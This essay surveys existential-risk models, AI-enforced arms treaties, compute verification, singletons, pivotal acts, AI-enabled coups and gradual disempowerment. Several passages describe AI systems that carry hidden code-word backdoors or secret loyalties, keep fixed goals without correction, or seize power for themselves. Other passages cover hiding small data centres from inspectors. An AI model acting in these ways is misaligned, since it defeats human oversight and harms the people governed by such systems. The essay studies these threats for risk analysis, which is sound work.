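The hazard falls whenever safety goods grow more than $\epsilon/\beta$ times as fast as consumption. Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, the best allocation of work makes the hazard fall exponentially. Risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 1% of its value annually, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 10%, but the hazard takes nearly 700 years to reach 0.01% per century. A reader in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why the graphs span hundreds of years when debates about AI usually consider the next 20 to 100. AI might reconcile these timescales by speeding everything up. If consumption and safety both grew ten times as fast, the hazard would reach the same level in about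 70 years, and the total risk would be about 1%.

However, Aschenbrenner finds that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if research becomes less and less productive and consumption raises the hazard much more strongly than safety goods lower it.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) start from a similar equation in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach a much more pessimistic result. In their "mounting risk" scenario, AI has taken over the economy and serves human consumption well, but its goals became fixed before anybody realised that growth was raising the risk, so it produces no safety goods. The hazard therefore rises with consumption, and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

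Extinction remains certain if the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption. The expected time to extinction is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\epsilon g}}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and consumption starts at subsistence. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, this comes to about 177 years if the economy grows by 5% a year and 72 years if it grows by 30%. Growth that shortens the danger for Aschenbrenner shortens human survival here. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that levels off below a ceiling, and extinction is still only a matter of time, as it is with any hazard that never falls towards zero. They expect the outcome to be different if the AI is corrigible, which for them means that it can revise its goals as it learns. Such an AI would notice the danger and spend more on safety, as people would in Aschenbrenner's model.

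| Model | What raises the hazard | Who reduces it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology only | The level of technology, up to a point | Nobody, but advanced technology is safer | Faster progress lowers total risk |
| Aschenbrenner, main result | Consumption | A society that makes the best use of its resources | Risk rises, then falls towards zero |
| Aschenbrenner, weak protection | Consumption, much more strongly than safety goods can offset | The same society | Catastrophe may be unavoidable |
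| Growiec and Prettner, mounting risk | Consumption in an economy run by AI | Nobody | Extinction is certain eventually |

### Who would pay for it

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but doubts two of its assumptions. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who worry about existential risk mostly fear rogue AI and engineered pathogens, which come from better technology and would be little affected by cutting consumption. Replacing consumption with technology in the model may not preserve the result, because the consumption and safety sectors both depend on technology, and safety research can create dangers of its own. Later work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answers this by tying the hazard directly to the level of technology, but it doesn't remove the problem of dangerous safety research, such as work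 on asteroid deflection.

Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. In the model, the hazard falls because society allocates its resources in the best way, and real societies don't. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let others pay for it. Most of the benefit goes to people who aren't born yet, which gives politicians who face elections every few years less reason to fund it.

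How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. If countries always make a tenth of the safety goods they should, and $\beta$ is 1, the hazard is ten times higher at every moment but still falls by 1% a year. It takes about 230 years longer to fall to 0.01% per century, and the chance of a catastrophe along the way rises from about 10% to 63%. If AI made everything grow ten times faster, that chance would drop back to about 10%. A steady shortfall in safety goods therefore makes a catastrophe much more likely but doesn't make the time of perils permanent, and faster growth can compensate for it.

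Rivalry between states could do more damage. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman objected that the model treats risk as something humanity chooses together. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they become. If they put a fixed share of a growing economy into weapons, and safety never grows faster than the danger, the hazard doesn't fall, and AI would only help them build more. Shulman thinks people could have both very low existential risk and high consumption if they resolved these conflicts and understood the risks well.

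## Could AI-enforced treaties keep the peace?

Shulman proposes a treaty that nobody can break as the answer to rivalry between rich, well-armed countries. States would renounce war with weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems they had built and inspected together would enforce the agreement. Governments have signed many arms treaties without such enforcement, and have broken or abandoned a number of them because no higher authority can make them comply.

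### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so both would almost always prefer some settlement to fighting. The forum post *Freeing Thucydides* draws on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell to explain why wars happen anyway. Governments hide or misrepresent their strength, which makes a settlement hard to find, and they can't bind themselves to keep one. This second obstacle, called the commitment problem, is especially dangerous when one country is gaining power relative to another.

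Suppose countries A and B are disputing something worth 100 points, a war would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40 points from fighting, so any split that gives both more than 40 is better than war. But if A is growing fast and will soon have a 90% chance of winning, it will then expect 80 points from a war and have no reason to accept less. B would get 20 at most, so B does better by attacking now. A would gladly promise B 45 points forever, since the remaining 55 is more than A would get from a war today, but nothing would hold A to that promise once it was strong.

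In this simple model, B has a reason to attack early if

$$p' - p > \frac{c_A + c_B}{V}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are A's chances of winning now and later, $c_B$ is B's losses from a war now, $c_A$ is A's losses from a later war, and $V$ is the value of what they are fighting over. In the example, 0.4 is greater than 0.2. Nuclear weapons make the right-hand side enormous, which helps explain why nuclear powers rarely fight each other directly. AI that could find and destroy an enemy's missiles before launch would weaken this protection by raising $p'$ and lowering $c_A$.

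Inside a country, strangers can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them. States have sometimes built an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. No global institution has ever had both the trust of the great powers and the force to restrain them.

### Building the enforcer

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that countries that disagree about values but are willing to compromise could design an AI whose goal is the compromise, then give it enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes the steps in more detail in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The parties write down the terms and train an AI to understand and enforce them. They also make sure that every military and police AI or robot in their countries will obey the treaty and stop anyone from building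 systems that won't. They store copies of the original AI in several places. If a dispute arises, or if the working systems seem to have changed, the parties can restart an original copy and ask it what the terms meant. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a milder design without an armed enforcer, in which AI agents loyally carry out their government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a particular treaty. Each country keeps its own forces. This gives little protection while people can still carry out a violation themselves, but more as armies come to depend on AI.

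Both designs are what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls commitment devices, which either change the incentives for breaking a promise or remove the option to break it. Many such devices are conditional. For example, some American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states agree to do the same. An AI could handle far more complicated conditions. However, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments can be used for harm as well as good. A government could build an AI that was certain to carry out a threat, and if two rivals did this with incompatible demands, neither could back down.

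### Two nuclear powers

Until it expired in February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Suppose two countries with arsenals of that size, A and B, agree to keep 200 warheads each and to store the other 1,350 behind locks that only a jointly built AI can open. The AI receives data from sensors at weapons factories and missile bases. If it finds that A is secretly building warheads, it unlocks B's stockpile. A then gains little from cheating, and the AI needs no weapons of its own. This arrangement could go wrong in at least five ways.

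One country's engineers might train the treaty-enforcing AI to ignore that country's factories whenever it receives a certain code word. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Carl Shulman said that a model can behave normally almost always and then switch sides in response to a signal that would never occur by chance. Governments have the same problem with ordinary software: Russia and China can't examine Windows and be sure of finding every deliberate weakness. Letting both countries see the training data and repeat the training would help, but it might not be enough, since people have slipped weaknesses into open-source programs whose code anybody can read.

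The parties could use several models built by different teams and require them to vote. The protection would then depend on the voting rule.

| Whose agreement opens the locks | What one sabotaged model could do |
|---|---|
| Either country's model | Release its own side's warheads on a false report |
| Both countries' models | Block the response to a real violation |
| Any two of three models, one from a neutral country | Nothing alone, though two sabotaged models could do either |

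The vote with three models looks best, but it requires a neutral country that can build a model as good as the great powers' and resist their pressure.

If B is behind in AI, it may be unable to check A's work, and A may not want to share the model behind its advantage. Shulman suggests that B could use its weaker models to cross-examine A's stronger one under strict rules, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. That might settle some critical questions without B having to trust the stronger model.

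**Secret programmes.** Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3% to an arsenal of 1,550 but 25% to an arsenal of 200. If two countries had agreed to give up all their warheads, the one that hid fifty would have a monopoly. Inspection therefore has to improve as the cuts get deeper. A secret AI programme might be even worse, because it could produce a way to disable the locks.

If A had such a large lead that it expected a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose it only 1 point out of the 100 at stake, it would accept no settlement that gave it less than 98. A treaty would still be possible, but B might prefer to attack before A gained such a lead. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that rising stakes will push countries towards a deal, but a commenter on the post objects that they could make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war instead. Either is possible, and much depends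 on whether a trustworthy enforcer is available before the fear becomes acute.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. Expensive gestures prove little, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from preventing an early attack and would make the same gestures. Intentions can also change when a government gains power or its leaders are replaced. A stronger measure would be to keep a large share of America's AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. However, a loss that looks huge today might matter little to a country that powerful AI had made rich. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals doubt that a decisive lead is possible, since modest reassurance might then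 be enough to prevent an attack.

A treaty's terms may stop suiting one side. Suppose after 30 years A has a new enemy and wants more than the 200 warheads the treaty allows. The treaty could become intolerable if the AI never lets anyone leave, but it offers little assurance if leaving is easy. The parties could let A leave after several years' notice, with B free to take its own warheads out of storage in the meantime. MacAskill notes that AI-enforced treaties needn't last indefinitely to be useful.

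A treaty's terms could also be bad from the start. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that if AI systems are loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could divide the world's wealth among themselves and make the arrangement permanent. Peace on those terms could be an existential catastrophe.

AI might change the balance of power before anyone knows how to build an AI that both sides can trust. Patell and Guest report that chips able to enforce limits on the AI they run may take several years to develop. Until then, countries have to rely on ordinary treaties and whatever inspectors can check.

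### What inspectors can check

Inspectors need to know what AI systems a country is building and whether a particular system will do what its owners say. They are much closer to answering the first question.

Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If monitoring at a data centre failed, inspectors could cut off its power. Chips that a country already owns and has hidden are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators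 could probably trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

The table shows how the outward signs of a data centre disappear as it gets smaller. Size is the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or the equivalent in other chips.

| Size of the site | Power use | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
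| 1,000 chips | About 1 megawatt | Little, since hotels and hospitals use similar cooling |
| 100 chips | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test with satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a country hides its sites, inspectors can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

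Four of the proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above limits that range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. If each chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the highest limit in less than ten months. A strict limit is therefore easy to break in secret, but raising it would permit training runs that may themselves be dangerous. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so the limit would have to fall over time, and sites large enough to break it would become harder to find.

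*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of the sites a country declares as possible now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that visits can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. The most thorough audits, which would look for active deception, are not yet feasible.

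Researchers are trying to make inspection less intrusive. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current a chip draws shows what it is doing. The measurements come from a single Nvidia H200 and include training runs hidden inside the ordinary work of serving users. Testing one chip in a laboratory is much easier than policing a hostile state's data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips. That would give inspectors raw evidence of what the cluster did, but they would still have to work out whether the treaty allowed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends combining several kinds of check, including protection for whistleblowers, so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

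Checking what a model will do is at a much earlier stage. Under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. MacAskill's plan depends on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, becoming good enough for both sides to read an AI's aims directly, which nobody can do reliably today. Patell and Guest add that people with access to a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so inspectors would have to show that nobody had altered the model since they last checked it.

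Using AI to enforce a treaty requires the checks on AI that are least developed. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that countries will be reluctant to sign an agreement with a party that can't show its AI agents will comply, and today no party could show that about a highly capable system.

### Agreements between governments today

Even with inspection tools, governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, fears a similar result with AI. Inspectors who check a data centre may learn how a company trains its models or which military projects it supports, so governments limit their access. This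 leaves doubts, which opponents of the treaty use to demand more inspection, and more inspection makes spying easier. Better AI could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

Some Americans doubt that inspection could ever be enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American law forces the United States to comply. Unlike an ordinary promise, an enforcer that both countries could verify would answer this objection.

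Existing treaties offer little to build on. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years. Negotiations are slow even when governments want an agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) notes that START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, took nine years to negotiate.

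In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva decided to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which they had been discussing there since 2014. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules binding, and accepting binding rules would be a much smaller step than letting a shared AI control their weapons.

### Several powers without a world government

AI-enforced treaties could plausibly lower the risk of war among several powers without a world government. Each country could keep its own laws and leaders and give up only the ability to break particular promises. Even a treaty that lasted 20 years would be valuable if those were the years when countries were most afraid of one another's AI.

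Ending the time of perils would take far more reliable treaties than past ones. Suppose each collapse of a treaty among the great powers carried a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. To keep the risk from this source no higher than 0.01% per century, the treaty could have at most a 1% chance of collapsing in any century. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 31 years. Separate treaties between pairs of countries would be even less reliable, because any one of them could collapse. The nine countries with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, and if each pair's treaty had a 1% chance of collapsing in a century, the chance that at least one would collapse in that time is about 30%. A single treaty for all nine would avoid this problem, provided it could survive one member leaving.

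Nuclear war is also only a small part of total existential risk. Ord puts its existential risk at 1 in 1,000 per century, so a perfect nuclear treaty would remove about a tenth of a percentage point from the 8 or 9% risk that would remain without unaligned AI. Treaties on engineered pathogens could reduce risk more, but compliance is harder to check. Daley notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspection. Treaties between governments also wouldn't stop terrorist groups unless they required each government to police its own territory and included a way to check that it did.

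*Freeing Thucydides* expects small agreements to grow into larger ones, because countries that can trust the enforcer would prefer to settle their remaining disputes permanently. On this view, they would eventually hand over all their military power to the enforcer, which would become a singleton. The countries could still limit what it was allowed to do and require everyone's consent to change its rules. But if they had built it wrongly, they could not force it to respect those limits once it held all the weapons.

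## Would one dominant power make the world safer?

A treaty enforcer that held all the weapons would be one kind of singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, also counts a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligence that guarantees security in the background and otherwise leaves people alone.

Any singleton, meaning a world order with one agency at the top, can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's case for a good singleton rests on this. States build weapons they would rather do without because rivals might build them first. A singleton would have no rival to race against, and it could police dangerous technology everywhere, including in countries that would otherwise shelter that technology.

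Suppose that 20 states could each develop a technology that would destroy humanity, and that each has a 5% chance per century of going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. If a single agency with the same 5% chance decides for everyone, the risk is 5%.

This matters only if such technologies exist. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Bostrom says the case for global governance and surveillance grows roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

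### How AI might produce a singleton

One developer or state might gain a decisive lead, one large enough to stop everyone else from catching up. If two developers' AI improves at the same exponential rate and one is six months ahead, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if AI speeds up its own development, it would grow faster than exponentially, so a small lead could soon become decisive. The table shows an extreme version, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to capability and both developers follow the same curve, six months apart.

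| Time until the leader's curve becomes vertical | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 |

No real growth curve becomes vertical, so a follower six months behind the leader would reach the limits of the technology about six months after the leader does. The lead produces a singleton only if the leader uses those months to stop the follower. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to prevent a Soviet bomb.

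In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on a breakthrough long enough to realign world politics. AI weakens this argument. If it made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. But the leader would still have to disarm countries with nuclear weapons, perhaps within those six months.

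Countries might also create a singleton together. Caplan thinks major moves towards world government will happen democratically or not at all, and points to the European Union, whose members slowly gave up sovereignty without being conquered. Bostrom notes that a catastrophe could speed this up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government, and concludes that a government should lead the project. A private company's AGI would by default follow the chief executive or the company's own rules, and nobody designed those rules to govern political power. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

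### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single, large action that moves humanity off a dangerous path. In the usual example, the first group with aligned AGI destroys the chips (GPUs) that other groups would need to build their own. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "burn all GPUs". He argues that no action weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to stop everyone else from building AGI.

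Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, breaks the argument for a pivotal act into three steps. First, unaligned AGI could cause human extinction. Second, if the first group to build AGI makes it safe but other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version eventually. Third, the first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force. Critch accepts the first two steps, but notes that the whole world, not just the first group, would be allowing the other projects to continue. He argues that the third step doesn't follow, because the group could instead show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments regulate everyone.

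Critch also thinks merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or trust new colleagues. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Staff who leave will tell other companies about the plan, and those companies will race harder because they fear an attack. The act would also require people to trust an enormous intervention to a new AGI that might be deceiving them.

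Critch thinks humanity should develop equipment that can destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, but that AGI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to build it.

A commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts mostly don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to act in time. The case for planning such an act depends heavily on how likely cooperation is to succeed. Suppose cooperation has a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe, planning a pivotal act frightens people enough to lower that to 50%, and the act is available if cooperation fails. The plan then improves humanity's chances only if the act would work more than 20% of the time. But if cooperation has only a 5% chance, and the plan lowers it to 3%, the act needs to work only about 2% of the time. So two people could agree with Critch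 about the harm planning does and still disagree about whether to plan.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggests that many institutions could share the work. One example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts.

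Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. The objection is fair because a network that can shut down any computer is close to a singleton, however many institutions helped to build it. But the number of builders affects who controls it afterwards. States that each supply a necessary part can demand safeguards before they hand it over, which nobody could do if one company built the whole system in secret.

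Another participant pointed out that holding back makes a project less likely to cause a disaster itself, but doesn't make a disaster less likely overall. American regulators reduced the harm from faulty Covid tests by restricting testing early in the pandemic, but the lack of tests did much more harm. *Pivotal acts means something specific* also objects to general rules such as "heroism never makes a big difference in real life", because AGI may be an exception. That is a reason to keep discussing pivotal acts, but it doesn't show that any particular company could carry one out safely.

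### Seizing power without help

Even a successful pivotal act would leave a few people with power over every government. In the past, anyone who seized power needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take over, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and planners who might refuse. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* lists the three dangers they identify. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to institutions. Someone could give the systems loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, cyberwarfare and other skills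 useful in a coup.

A coup that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, that chance is about 90%.

AI could also help the new rulers stay in power. According to Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, human labour will become worthless soon after AGI, and whoever can spend the most on running AI will have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. A general strike would then achieve little, and the government could pay for its armies without taxing people.

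A coup by people might also end in an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it while it did so. If the AI then handed power to them, that would be some evidence that alignment was working, but they would get that evidence only after the AI had the chance to keep power for itself.

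### Why tyrannies have ended so far

People can recover from a coup if the new regime eventually falls. In his chapter, Caplan looks at why the most extreme regimes of the twentieth century ended. Hitler faced no serious opposition inside Germany once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life if he had fought fewer wars. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of people starved.

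The Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the suffering their regimes caused. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao, moved China towards a market economy. Gorbachev's moderate reforms ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

According to Caplan, these leaders lost faith in the system mainly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could close its borders to keep its future leaders from making such comparisons, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind, until a foreign power could remove it at little risk. A world government would not face this dilemma because its leaders would have no outside world to envy and no rivals to keep up with. A world divided among a few totalitarian states,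 as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

AI could weaken the dilemma even without a world government. A closed country that used AI systems as researchers could keep inventing things without letting its human scientists travel or read foreign books. Caplan expected other technologies to help regimes with succession, for example by exposing doubters in the ruling party with brain scans or extending the dictator's life. Better surveillance of ordinary people worried him less, because the later Soviet Union kept its population afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year.

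Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The last column converts each estimate into a constant risk per century.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% | 0.3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% | 1.0% |
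| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Only one country remains | 25% | 2.8% |

On these figures, political unification makes a lasting world tyranny 250 times more likely. Existential security requires a risk of no more than 0.01% per century. A world with as many countries as today just meets that standard, but the risk in a united world is nearly 300 times the limit.

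Caplan admits that the figures involve guesswork. In a blog post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that anyone who came to fear for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance below 1%, using a highly simplified calculation. Even a regime that lasted a thousand years might eventually fall, in which case it would not be an existential catastrophe. But Caplan largely dismissed AI as a route to world government, so his 5% is probably too low for anyone who takes that route seriously.

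Bostrom lists similar safeguards that a singleton would lose. If one of many states adopts a ruinous system, its rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and its reformers can point to better examples elsewhere.

If each of the 20 states in the earlier example had an independent 5% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, the chance that all of them would do so would be less than one in a trillion trillion. A singleton with the same chance of turning bad would have a 5% risk. Tyranny does spread between countries, so the true risk with 20 states would be much higher, but it would reach 5% only if all of them always failed together. A singleton therefore protects people from disasters that any one state could cause, but its failure could bring disasters that would otherwise require every state to fail.

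MacAskill gives two further reasons to fear a global dictator. People who seek such power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. And a regime that is secure for only ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 90% chance of surviving each stage would have a 35% chance of lasting through ten stages, which add up to more than 10,000 years. If it instead faced a 10% risk every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be almost zero.

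### Surviving under a tyranny

Whether a singleton would make the world safer may depend on whether "safer" means a lower risk of extinction or a lower existential risk. A permanent tyranny, which Ord calls an enforced dystopia, is an existential catastrophe even if humanity survives. Even a fairly kind singleton could waste most of humanity's potential, for example by forbidding change forever.

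One dominant power would probably lower the risk of extinction once it was in place. It would end wars between great powers, and even a cruel dictator has good reason to prevent pandemics and asteroid impacts. But other countries might fight to stop anyone from creating it, possibly with nuclear weapons. Caplan notes that totalitarian regimes have failed to spot some major disasters until it was too late. A single worldwide security system would also give a rogue AI just one target.

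Existential risk is harder to judge because the singleton itself could be the catastrophe. Suppose that creating a singleton carries a 25% chance of permanent tyranny, and that a good one would remove every other danger. Suppose also that without a singleton, humanity faces the 8.7% risk per century that Ord's figures imply if AI is harmless. After a little over three centuries, the chance of having avoided catastrophe without a singleton would fall below the 75% chance with one, and it would keep falling. Anyone who expects the other risks to stay that high forever therefore has a reason to accept the risk of tyranny.

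If treaties and physical defences would instead bring risk close to zero after two centuries, humanity would have about an 83% chance of surviving those centuries without a singleton, which is better than 75%. The comparison also depends on how bad a tyranny would be, and Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were as far below extinction as a good future is above it, the gamble would be worth taking only if the other risks stayed high for more than seven centuries.

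Both comparisons assume that a good singleton stays good. A democratic world government with a 0.5% chance per century of decaying into permanent tyranny would face far less risk than we do today, but that risk would still be 50 times too high for existential security.

### Dividing the power

Countries could try to get some of the benefits of a singleton without giving anyone complete control. Suppose seven members share an authority that can use force against dangerous projects, and each independently has a 10% chance of falling to a tyrant during some period. The voting rule would determine what any tyrants could do.

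| Votes needed to use force | Chance that tyrants have enough votes | Chance that tyrants can block a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of seven | 52% | Practically zero |
| Four of seven | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Five of seven | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| All seven | Practically zero | 52% |

Requiring four or five of seven votes is much safer than having one ruler. But that advantage depends on the members failing independently, and AI could make them fail together. If all seven used AI from one developer, a secret loyalty in that AI could give the developer all seven votes. Each member would need to be able to inspect the systems thoroughly or build its own, and no member could be allowed to hold all the hardware.

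MacAskill proposes three ways to prevent autocracy after AGI. People could keep today's democracies democratic, limit how far today's dictators can secure their rule with AI, and make sure that no dictatorship comes to dominate the world. The most obvious way to achieve the third is for democracies to get ahead and stay ahead. If they succeeded, no outside power could correct them, so stopping them from becoming autocratic would matter even more than it does now.

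Readers of an earlier Caplan post on Econlib (2005) disagreed about whether a constitution could do that. One thought a carefully planned world federation would be fairly safe, partly because a would-be dictator could not cite a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions and would ignore them more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

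If the dominant power were a federation, people could still leave a badly governed member for a better one. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. Caplan argues that competition makes governments treat people better, because they want to keep their population and capital, and that it reveals which policies work. Both benefits would survive if members ran their own affairs and people could move freely between them, but no outside power could intervene if the federation itself turned bad.

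A narrower option is an authority that controls a few weapons and leaves everything else to national governments. This would work much better for nuclear weapons and the largest AI systems, which need uranium or chips that inspectors can track, than for pathogens. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. He argues that a world environmental agency would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because so many activities affect the environment. Many activities could also produce a pathogen, so an authority over pathogens would have a similarly wide reach.

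A world authority limited to nuclear weapons, like a perfect nuclear treaty, would not reduce the much larger risk from engineered pandemics. Clean indoor air and other physical defences could reduce that risk without anyone searching freezers for pathogens, so the better those defences are, the less power a world authority would need.

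## Could people lose control even if AI follows instructions?

Voting rules and rival states protect people from tyrants partly because governments need their people. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without human labour and consent. AI could gradually end that need by taking over the work, they say, without a coup or a rogue system. They add that aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

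### Where people have been indispensable

Most people live on wages and have bargaining power because they can refuse to work. If AI replaces them, they lose the income and the bargaining power. They also lose their say in economic decisions, because a manager who takes a day to approve a purchase delays AI that could complete it in a second.

Ways of life that left people unable to work or raise children have tended to die out. Once AI does the work, a belief could spread even if it ruined the people who held it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, agrees with this point but rejects much of the rest of the argument. AI would also produce most of what people read and watch, and might learn to exploit their weaknesses.

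In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from income tax and social security contributions, most of it from wages. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were poor or badly educated. AI could also give it more influence over what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Some oil-rich states already get most of their money without taxing wages, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of income makes it easier for a government to ignore its people but doesn't guarantee that it will.

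A loss in one system can cause losses in the others. People with less money have less political influence, and a government that depends on AI companies may write laws to suit them. Suppose each unit of lost influence leads to a further loss of $g$ units elsewhere. An initial loss $L$ then grows to

$$L\,(1 + g + g^2 + \cdots) = \frac{L}{1-g}$$

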